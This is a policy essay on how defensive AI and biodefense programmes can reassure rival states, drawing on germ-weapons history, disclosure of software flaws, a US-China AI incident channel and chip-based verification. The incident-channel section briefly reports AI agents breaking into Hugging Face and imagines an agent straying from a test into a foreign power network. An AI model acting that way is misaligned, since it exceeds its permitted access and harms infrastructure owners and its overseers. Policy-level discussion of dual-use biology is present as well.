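This is a reason to be cautious about Tucker's argument, but it doesn't refute it. Cross and Carus agree that fear of an enemy's germ weapons motivated some programmes, especially before the treaty took effect in 1975. They object to treating fear as the main cause without evidence. They also note that arms races have usually involved weapons that rivals can see and count, such as battleships and missiles. A government cannot count a rival's hidden germ weapons, so it cannot tell when it has caught up.

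Their most reassuring claim is that no country threatened by another's suspected programme has recently started its own. It is hard to know how reliable this claim is, because they also say that intelligence services can rarely detect small secret programmes. Tucker's spiral could also begin without any weapons, since a government that fears a rival's research may respond by expanding its own threat characterization, which would be legal and would worry the rival in turn.

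### The accusations about Ukraine

Some accusations don't come from fear. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it claimed that laboratories there were developing germ weapons with American money. The Pentagon had been paying since 2005 to make Ukrainian laboratories safer and better at monitoring disease. In March, the United Nations' disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. In November, Russia asked the council to investigate, but only China voted with it.

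Several things suggest that Russia's accusations were propaganda. They gave Russia a justification for a war it had already begun. Some were bizarre, such as the claim that the laboratories were studying how migrating birds could carry disease into Russia. Russia also publicized the accusations months before it raised them through the treaty's formal procedure, although a government that truly feared an attack would want inspectors to arrive before anyone could remove the evidence. Leitenberg also describes an earlier Soviet campaign, which began in 1949 and falsely accused the United States of using germ weapons around the world, most famously in the Korean War.

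Some Russian officials may have believed their own government's claims, much as Soviet scientists believed the worst about Nixon. The campaign also used real facts. The money came from the Pentagon, the laboratories held dangerous germs, and Ukraine destroyed samples as Russian troops advanced. Russia called the destruction a cover-up, but a careful laboratory would also destroy samples if shells might hit its freezers, and the World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to do so.

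Military funding makes such stories easier to tell. Enemark had warned years earlier that biodefense research at American nuclear weapons laboratories could make other countries nervous, whatever the researchers were doing. But according to Cross and Carus, the Russian campaign persuaded few people outside Russia and its allies, and there is no evidence that it led any country to develop germ weapons.

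Gorbovsky's 2001 complaint deserves more weight than the claims about Ukraine, though he too had political reasons to make it. He objected to a specific experiment that the United States admitted planning, and anyone could check that experiment against the treaty.

### What does AI change?

AI lets researchers study a dangerous germ before it exists. In 2023 researchers at Harvard and Oxford published EVEscape, a model that predicts which mutations would help a virus avoid the antibodies people already have. Using only information from before the COVID-19 pandemic, it anticipated many of the mutations that later spread. A vaccine developer could use such predictions to prepare for next year's variant, but they would also interest someone who wanted to defeat the vaccine.

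This resembles the list of software flaws, which defenders can use to schedule repairs and attackers can use to break in. But a software company can often release a repair within days of learning about a flaw, while a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, so a prediction about a virus stays dangerous for longer. However, an attacker would still have to make the virus and find out whether it behaved as predicted.

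AI also makes hypothetical threats easier to generate. Enemark worried in 2006 that defense planners with overactive imaginations could keep researchers busy forever, leaving the United States in a germ weapons race with itself. At that time, a team of scientists needed months to investigate each imagined germ. A model can generate thousands of them in a day, and planners may find it hard to ignore the alarming ones.

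Outsiders can see little of the work done on computers, and a model that designs weapons can run in the same data center as one that designs vaccines. Germ factories, by contrast, need equipment, supplies and waste disposal. According to Brugger, one apparent aim of the Nevada project was to find out whether a small plant gave off recognizable signs.

A Cambridge researcher quoted by Cross and Carus points out that physical testing remains necessary. However, AI could reduce the amount. Suppose a secret weapons programme needs 500 laboratory experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of giving it away. The programme has a less than 1 percent chance of staying hidden (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007). If a model narrows the search to 20 experiments, that chance rises to about 82 percent (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82).

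Fewer experiments would also make genuine biodefense safer. Many of Tucker's objections were to creating new germs, which can escape or be stolen. If a model can show that an existing drug would probably work against a modified germ, nobody may need to make the germ. But skipping the experiment also removes evidence that could reassure a rival.

The treaty is poorly suited to this work. Enemark says that simulating a smallpox attack on a computer does not break international law. The treaty forbids developing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. A genetic sequence in a file is probably not a "biological agent", but a lawyer could argue that designing an agent is the first step in developing one. Governments have not settled this question, and a rival that discovered the file would still have to guess what its owner meant to do with it.

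### Secrecy that protects and alarms

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. During the Cold War, the United States published or declassified technical reports on its old germ weapons. Leitenberg says the Soviet Union apparently acquired and copied some of the designs, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American model. The CIA later rebuilt a Soviet bomblet for Clear Vision. It may not have been the same model, but the American reports had apparently helped create the kind of threat the CIA was studying.

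An AI model's predictions would be even easier to steal than a paper report, and a terrorist group might be able to use them without doing the original research. Full openness about the most hazardous results would therefore be reckless. But a rival government cannot tell whether a file is secret because terrorists might misuse it or because it describes a weapon. Leonard told Miller and colleagues that openness was important evidence of a "clean heart," and a defensive programme has to give up some of that evidence when it keeps hazardous results secret.

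AI will probably make this conflict worse, because the most useful predictions are often the most dangerous. Scientists can publish a forecast that a virus will become slightly more contagious, but they should not publish a reliable method for defeating every available vaccine, even if they found it while trying to develop a better vaccine.

### From wastewater monitoring to agent design

The table ranks seven activities by how much they should worry a reasonable rival, from least to most. The order is a judgment that draws on distinctions that Tucker and Enemark make, though neither proposed this list. An activity ranks as more worrying if it would help an attacker, if it explores a threat that nobody is known to have created, or if outsiders cannot see it.

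| | Activity | What could reassure a rival | What could worry a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring wastewater and clinics for outbreaks | An attacker already knows that an outbreak is coming | The same laboratories could do other work |
| 2 | Developing broad drugs and faster vaccine production | Both are useful against natural disease | Factories that make vaccines may also be able to grow germs |
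| 3 | Making a vaccine against one likely weapon agent | It protects people from a known danger | It could protect troops from a germ that their own side plans to use |
| 4 | Publishing predictions about a virus that is already spreading | Anyone can read and check the results | The results show how the virus could escape immunity |
| 5 | Simulating attacks in secret | No one makes a germ, and the results help emergency planners | The simulation shows which attacks would do the most harm |
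| 6 | Making a small amount of a known modified strain | The strain already exists elsewhere | The laboratory gains a germ that may defeat vaccines |
| 7 | Using AI to design new agents in a classified programme | Very little that an outsider can check | The programme creates designs for weapons that no enemy is known to have |

Even wastewater monitoring may attract suspicion. ORF Middle East argues that others could use the tools and knowledge behind genetic monitoring of outbreaks to cause harm, and mentions the scrutiny of China's genomic surveillance. But those concerns were about the misuse of people's genetic data, and detecting a virus in wastewater does not make the virus more dangerous.

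Tucker's description of broad drugs and rapid vaccine production as "unequivocally defensive" is slightly too generous, because a country that could protect its people from any germ would have less to fear from releasing one. Vaccine work has also been used as a cover. Biopreparat, the civilian organization where Alibek worked, presented itself as a vaccine maker while it developed weapons. Still, a country that wants these drugs and vaccines to fight natural disease doesn't need to invent a new germ, so it can show visitors most of its work.

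Signs of vaccination against a single agent have alarmed the United States itself. According to Enemark, one reported reason the American military worried about anthrax before the 1991 Gulf War was that captured Iraqi soldiers had antibodies to it. Iraq did have anthrax weapons, but the antibodies alone could not have proved it, because a defensive vaccine or natural exposure could also produce them.

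Simulated attacks can look bad even when they are useful. A scientist at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modeled smallpox releases and told the Washington Post, "We're trying to be the best terrorists we can be." The results helped officials decide whether to vaccinate everyone or only people near an outbreak. Enemark cites the work as an example of defensive information that an attacker could also use.

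An activity's place on the list also depends on who does it and how openly. Predicting variants is more suspicious if an army does it in secret, and less so if a public university publishes the method. Sudden changes also raise suspicion, which is why the KGB watched for new vaccination campaigns and not old ones. If a government classified a vaccine project that had been open for years, a rival would want to know what the scientists had found.

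The table ranks designing a new agent on a computer above making a modified strain that already exists elsewhere, even though the physical strain is less safe because it can escape. A government that recreates a known strain can point to the threat it is answering, as the Pentagon could with the Russian anthrax, but a government that invents a new agent can only claim that someone else might have thought of it. Building and testing a device to spread the agent would be worse than anything in the table, because the treaty forbids such devices whatever the reason.

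American officials have tried to distinguish known threats from imagined ones. In 2004 Colonel Gerald Parker of the Department of Homeland Security said the new biodefense center would not make germs more dangerous merely to see what happened. It might test a modification if "validated" information suggested that someone else had already made it. The rule is sensible, but as Tucker noted, other countries may still see the work as cover for a weapons programme. They cannot see the intelligence that justified it.

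Biodefense research can also come to resemble weapons work through small steps. In 2003 government-funded scientists at Saint Louis University repeated a published experiment that had made a mouse virus deadlier, and found a combination of drugs that protected mice from it. They later applied the technique to a related virus that can infect people, although nobody was known to have made such a virus as a weapon. The second experiment took new laboratory work, which gave reviewers a chance to object. With an AI model, the scientists might only have to change the name of the virus and rerun the program.

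## What makes a defensive AI programme less alarming to a rival?

A government's promise that its AI programme is defensive is weak evidence, because a government planning an attack would promise the same. A rival learns more from steps that would hinder a government with hostile plans, such as reporting a software flaw that the government's own spies could have used.

### Sharing the defense

Reagan first suggested sharing missile defense with the Soviet Union within a week of his March 1983 speech. He repeated the idea in a 1984 election debate, and his opponent, Walter Mondale, objected to giving the Soviets America's most advanced technology. In a July 1986 letter to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, Reagan proposed specific terms. A country that wanted to deploy a shield after 1991 would first have to propose a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two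 years of talks failed, it could deploy after giving six months' notice.

Gorbachev told Reagan at their Reykjavik summit that October that he could not take the offer seriously. The United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery, so he saw no reason to expect it to share a missile shield. Reagan would also leave office long before a shield was ready, and a later president could drop the promise. American officials also had reason to hesitate, because Soviet engineers who knew how the interceptors recognized warheads could design better decoys.

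Software is easier to share than missile defenses, and the developer can hand it over immediately instead of promising it for later. The best example is the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote repairs for 11. On average, the systems took 45 minutes to submit a repair.

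The reported cost was about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* specifies that this is the cost per successful task. A task could be either proving that a flaw exists or repairing it, so finding and fixing one flaw may have cost more. The seven teams together spent about $359,000 on computing.

DARPA released four of the systems on the day it announced the winner and promised the other three within weeks. A Chinese bank can use one of these systems to inspect the bank's private code, which it could not do with the model in Project Glasswing. The bank can also read the system's code to check for hidden functions. A future American president can't take back copies that people in China have already downloaded.

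The released systems were hard to use at first. *OSS-CRS* (2026) examined all seven and found that they depended on computing infrastructure built for the contest. Its researchers adapted the winning system to run elsewhere and used it to find 10 previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects. The finalists kept working too, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of the $1.4 million the government had set aside for this work, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

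Companies that run critical infrastructure were slower to adopt the systems. Theori, which finished third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies thought their own security staff were good enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, had more success working with the U.S. health department to search medical devices for flaws.

A rival could still suspect that the United States had kept better tools for itself, since an open release does not reveal what a government has withheld. The systems also rely on large language models. The finalists used credits donated by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which do not offer their models in mainland China. A Chinese user could substitute a Chinese model, perhaps with worse results.

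Criminals can download the same systems and use them to find flaws to exploit. That is a real risk, but withholding the tools would do little to stop a state such as China, which can build its own. It would mainly hinder weaker attackers and weaker defenders, such as small software projects that could not afford anything else. Sharing therefore makes more sense for tools that a capable rival already has or will soon have. The argument for sharing the most advanced models is weaker, because restricting them at first can give defenders time to fix flaws.

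### Reporting software flaws

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a software flaw to the vendor or keep it for spying and attack. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017.

1. An agency that finds or buys knowledge of an unknown flaw submits it to a review board and recommends reporting or keeping it.
2. The NSA, which handles the board's paperwork, tells the other members. They include the CIA and the departments of Homeland Security and Commerce, and they have five business days to object.
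3. If the members disagree, they weigh how many people use the software, how likely a rival is to find the flaw, and how much intelligence it could provide. They can settle the matter by a vote.
4. If the board decides to report the flaw, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If the board decides to keep it, members review that decision every year.

When an American agency reports a flaw in software used in both the United States and China, it gives up a possible way into Chinese computers, and China can sometimes see this happen. In January 2020, for example, the NSA publicly took credit for reporting a serious flaw in Windows to Microsoft.

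But China cannot see which flaws the agencies keep. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. At that rate, an agency that found 100 flaws a year would keep up to nine. If AI helped it find 10,000, it could keep up to 900 while disclosing the same share. The percentage also does not show whether the agency kept the most dangerous flaws. An intelligence report released in 2025 said the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept.

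The rules have other gaps. Agencies may have to keep a flaw secret under an agreement with a foreign government or with the company that sold it to them. The rules also don't cover flaws that a private company finds with its own AI, unless a government agency learns of them.

The best-known example of what can go wrong when an agency keeps a software flaw secret is EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, a program called WannaCry used the flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries, including China, and disrupted British hospitals. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American agencies keep flaws secret even when hospitals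 depend on the software.

China, by contrast, has required since September 2021 that companies supplying network products there report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule generally forbids people to publish details before a fix is ready, or to give unpublished flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. Chinese authorities expected prompt reports even about foreign software. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used around the world, and reported it to the program's American maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly.

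The rule has a plausible defensive purpose, since a ministry that hears of a flaw early can warn power companies and hospitals. But if a repair takes 60 days, the Chinese government can know about the flaw for 58 days before customers anywhere can fix it. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rule might help explain why Chinese government hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. Researchers writing for the Atlantic Council reported in 2023 that the ministry shares flaws with organizations linked to the Ministry of State Security, which American officials accuse of hacking foreign networks. These are good reasons for suspicion, but they do not show that hackers received any particular flaw through the reporting system.

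Each government could make its rule less alarming by keeping its intelligence services away from reports of software flaws. In 2016 Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House cybersecurity officials, proposed moving the NSA's administrative role to the Department of Homeland Security. China could similarly bar its reporting system from passing flaws to its intelligence services. Neither country could easily verify that the other had done so, and both would give up something their intelligence services value.

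AI could give rivals a rough check on each other's promises to disclose software flaws. Suppose countries A and B both promise to report every flaw they find in hospital software, and B's AI finds 100 flaws in a program that A says it has also searched. If A has an equally good tool but has reported only 40 of them, B has reason to ask about the other 60. The comparison would not prove that A was hiding anything, since A may have searched less carefully, but it would give B more evidence than a promise alone.

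### Declaring and opening biodefense work

Governments have agreed on confidence-building measures under the Biological Weapons Convention. These are steps such as declarations, visits or notifications meant to show a rival that an activity is not hostile. They introduced yearly declarations in 1986 and expanded them in 1991. Governments report their biodefense programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks and past weapons work.

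Just over 100 countries submitted a declaration in 2023, up from about 70 in 2010, but more than 80 parties still submitted nothing. Many of them have little biodefense to report and too few officials to fill in the forms, so a missing declaration is weak evidence of a secret programme. Submitting one is also weak evidence that a country has no such programme, since the Soviet Union submitted declarations while still developing germ weapons.

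After the United States left three secret projects out of its declarations, Tucker proposed that it list all of its biodefense activities, including classified ones, but omit technical details that could help someone make a weapon. Openness would be the default, and an agency that had to keep an experiment secret would explain why it had done the experiment and why it could not say more.

Russia would have learned from such a list that the Pentagon planned to recreate the modified anthrax strain, but not how to make it. The list would also have made later cheating riskier for the United States, because a rival that learned of an undeclared project could point to the omission without having to prove that the project was a weapon.

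For AI, the list would have to cover computer work as well as laboratories. A government could declare that it uses a model to predict how known viruses might escape vaccines, name the organization in charge, and say whether anyone tests the predictions in a laboratory. The government would not have to publish the model or its most dangerous results. A rival would still not know whether the list was complete, but it could compare the specific entries with its own intelligence.

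Tucker also wanted countries to do threat assessment together. He suggested a formal arrangement among the United States, Canada and the European Union, which already did some joint research. A government would find it harder to turn a project into weapons work if foreign scientists were part of it. But scientists from American allies might not reassure Russia, which could suspect all of them.

Tucker therefore also considered Russia a possible partner. Its scientists had useful knowledge and germ collections left from the Soviet programme. But in 2004 Russia still kept Western scientists out of its military biodefense laboratories. Joint work could also teach a partner things it might later use in a weapon. Since Russia's accusations about Ukraine, a joint programme on dangerous agents has looked even less likely. Joint work on disease detection or broad treatments would be a safer start.

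Visits can reveal more than documents do. In January 1991, American and British experts toured Soviet laboratories, where officials including Ken Alibek had tried to hide the weapons work. The visitors left convinced that a weapons programme existed. That December, Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation, and the abandoned weapons buildings convinced him that the United States had given up its programme. He later wrote that Soviet officials still wanted a report saying it had not.

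Visits are less useful when the accusing government does not want to learn that it is wrong. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to the Lugar Center, an American-funded laboratory that Russia had accused of weapons work. Experts from 17 countries saw nothing inconsistent with peaceful research. Russia declined to send anyone and kept making the accusations. The visit could still reassure governments that might otherwise have believed Russia.

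Governments are discussing stronger checks in a working group set up in 2022, whose agenda includes compliance, verification, confidence-building measures and transparency. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after the August 2026 session, delegates had only five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a 2027 review conference. They had made progress on a body to review new science, but the August talks did not produce an inspection system, and delegates were still divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology.

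President Trump proposed another approach in September 2025, when he told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to build an AI system to verify compliance with the treaty. He did not explain in the speech how it would work. The system might compare declarations with satellite images, scientific papers and equipment purchases, and flag inconsistencies for inspectors. A rival would want to know who had chosen the data and trained the model, especially if the system flagged it for possible cheating, and it would need a way to challenge mistakes.

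### The American-Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have begun to discuss what to do when AI goes wrong. Their first attempt, at a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, was difficult. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Chinese officials treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said they tended to see American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. Later that year the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

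Mythos renewed interest in talks in the spring of 2026. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. At a summit in Washington days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to continue a wider dialogue about AI.

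Such a channel could help if, for example, an AI agent strayed from a test in country A into an electricity network in country B. A's explanation will sound like an excuse if B finds the agent first. But if A calls before then, says where the agent is and explains how to remove it, B has better reason to believe the intrusion was an accident, because a government that was spying would normally lose valuable access by making that call.

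But A's government may not know whether its own country's AI caused an attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not determine until July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, an American official calling Beijing on July 16 could not have identified the cause.

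In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each country would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. Existing reporting deadlines may be too long for this. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers up to 15 days to report most incidents it covers, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A stray AI agent could cause a diplomatic crisis in much less than 15 days without putting anyone in physical danger.

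The channel also needs a clear definition of an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The definition needs to be narrow enough that reports of failed tests don't obscure serious warnings, but broad enough to include intrusions that officials could still stop as well as disasters. An agreement could cover any AI agent that enters the other country's infrastructure without permission, even if it has caused no damage.

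Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement included that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement would not necessarily stop a defensive AI system from acting alone, since disabling one hostile computer may not count as a major operation.

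Trump also announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would take place. By early December, neither government had published rules for the incident channel. The two leaders expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

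A hotline helps only if officials answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular calls about minor incidents could make officials more willing to use the hotline in a crisis. They would also give technical staff practice describing an intrusion quickly and without revealing more about their networks than necessary.

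### Advance notice of large deployments

Governments could also warn one another before they expand a defense. Under a 1986 agreement signed in Stockholm, European countries, the United States and Canada gave 42 days' notice of military exercises involving at least 13,000 troops. The notice made it easier to tell a planned exercise from preparations for a surprise attack.

A sudden surge in protection could look like preparation for war, so a schedule published months earlier would be more reassuring than an explanation given after the surge began. Country A might announce, for example, that all of its power companies will install a new cyber defense system to detect attacks between March and September. Before a vaccination campaign, it might publish the dates, the number of people to be vaccinated, the disease and the reason for choosing that disease.

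Giving notice is risky because a rival with hidden access to A's power stations would know when it was likely to lose that access, and might use it or hide it better before then. A could reduce this risk by announcing the general schedule but not the order in which companies will receive the system. It should not delay urgent repairs just to give notice, because criminals could exploit the flaws in the meantime. An agreement to give notice would therefore need an exception for emergencies, which a hostile government could abuse.

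Notice of a defensive deployment also has to reach the people who watch for attacks. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice did not reach Russian radar crews. They saw what could have been an American missile, and officials activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to order a nuclear response. A notice about an AI deployment could similarly sit in a foreign ministry while military cyber officers tried to figure out why a rival's networks were changing.

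Advance notice is most useful for planned deployments that would be visible anyway. It does little for a secret programme, and a government planning an attack could announce its precautions as a routine upgrade. But announcing them would give the rival months to improve its own defenses, so the attacker would lose much of the advantage of surprise.

### Openness and hidden work

Openness can help attackers, but governments do not have to reveal everything. A government can disclose the purpose, budget and location of a biodefense programme without publishing instructions for making a pathogen. It can also announce that it is protecting hospitals with AI without explaining which behavior would trigger an alarm. Even a list of laboratories carries some risk, because thieves could use it to find targets, but that risk is easier to justify when rivals already know about most of the sites.

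Declarations also cannot prove that a state has no secret projects, though they can make such projects harder to conceal. Suppose A has 100 biodefense projects and leaves 10 of them out of its declaration. If B's intelligence services learn about 10 of the 100 at random, they have about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one undeclared project. If A hides only one project, the chance falls to 10 percent.

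These figures are too optimistic because a government will guard its hidden projects more carefully than its declared ones. The example still shows why declarations work better against a large programme than a small one. Without a declaration, B could discover a secret project but could not show that A had tried to conceal it by leaving it off a list.

A treaty once banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside, and arms control inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and argue that AI has no comparable test. Researchers are trying to understand how AI models work internally, but their methods cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

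For this reason, Fujimoto and Benz suggest that confidence-building measures may be more realistic for now than formal limits on military AI. The same is probably true of defensive AI, since a limit on searching for software flaws would be hard to verify and could leave hospitals less secure. A rival should weigh declarations and visits alongside its own intelligence and should not reduce its defenses because of a declaration alone.

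### Assurances built into chips

Some researchers hope AI chips could provide the missing evidence. In *Part III*, the last report of a series on the idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a small processor to each powerful AI chip. It would record or restrict what the chip does and produce claims that outsiders could verify. A tamper-resistant case would protect the processor from the chip's owner.

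A might use such chips to prove that a data center had followed agreed rules for testing AI agents, without showing B the models or the code those models were inspecting. The chips might also enforce rules, for example by blocking any model that had not passed a safety test. This would be stronger than a promise, but several parts of the proposal remain unproven.

The case has to resist a government with time, money and physical possession of the chip. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs may not be secure enough and that countries may need to develop a new one together. Each country would also worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design, just as people have suspected the NSA of weakening two American encryption standards. As a safeguard, two rival groups of countries could each build a processor, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Both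 groups would still have to trust the case around the mechanism that compared the outputs, which might mean putting one group's case inside the other's.

Inspectors would have to supervise the factories too. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart or closely testing about one in a thousand finished devices. The table shows the results of their formula for different numbers of tampered devices, assuming that inspectors recognize every tampered device they test.

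| Tampered devices | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent |
| 100 | 10 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent |
| 5,000 | 99 percent |

Random testing would therefore make it hard to tamper with enough chips to train a large model in secret. It would do little to catch someone who needed to tamper with only one chip, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. Other safeguards, such as cameras in factories and random assignment of chips to customers, would have to protect against that.

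Countries would also have to account for powerful chips without the new processor, including any they had stockpiled or made in secret. Aarne and Petrie expect that small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain even if the system worked. Those amounts might be too small to train the largest models, but a government may not need many chips to search a few programs for flaws or design a biological agent.

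A chip's record of a computation also cannot show what people will do with the results. Suppose the record proves that a model searched a water company's software and found 12 flaws. It would look the same whether the operators planned to send the list to the software's maker or to their own hackers, so B would still need evidence that the flaws had been repaired.
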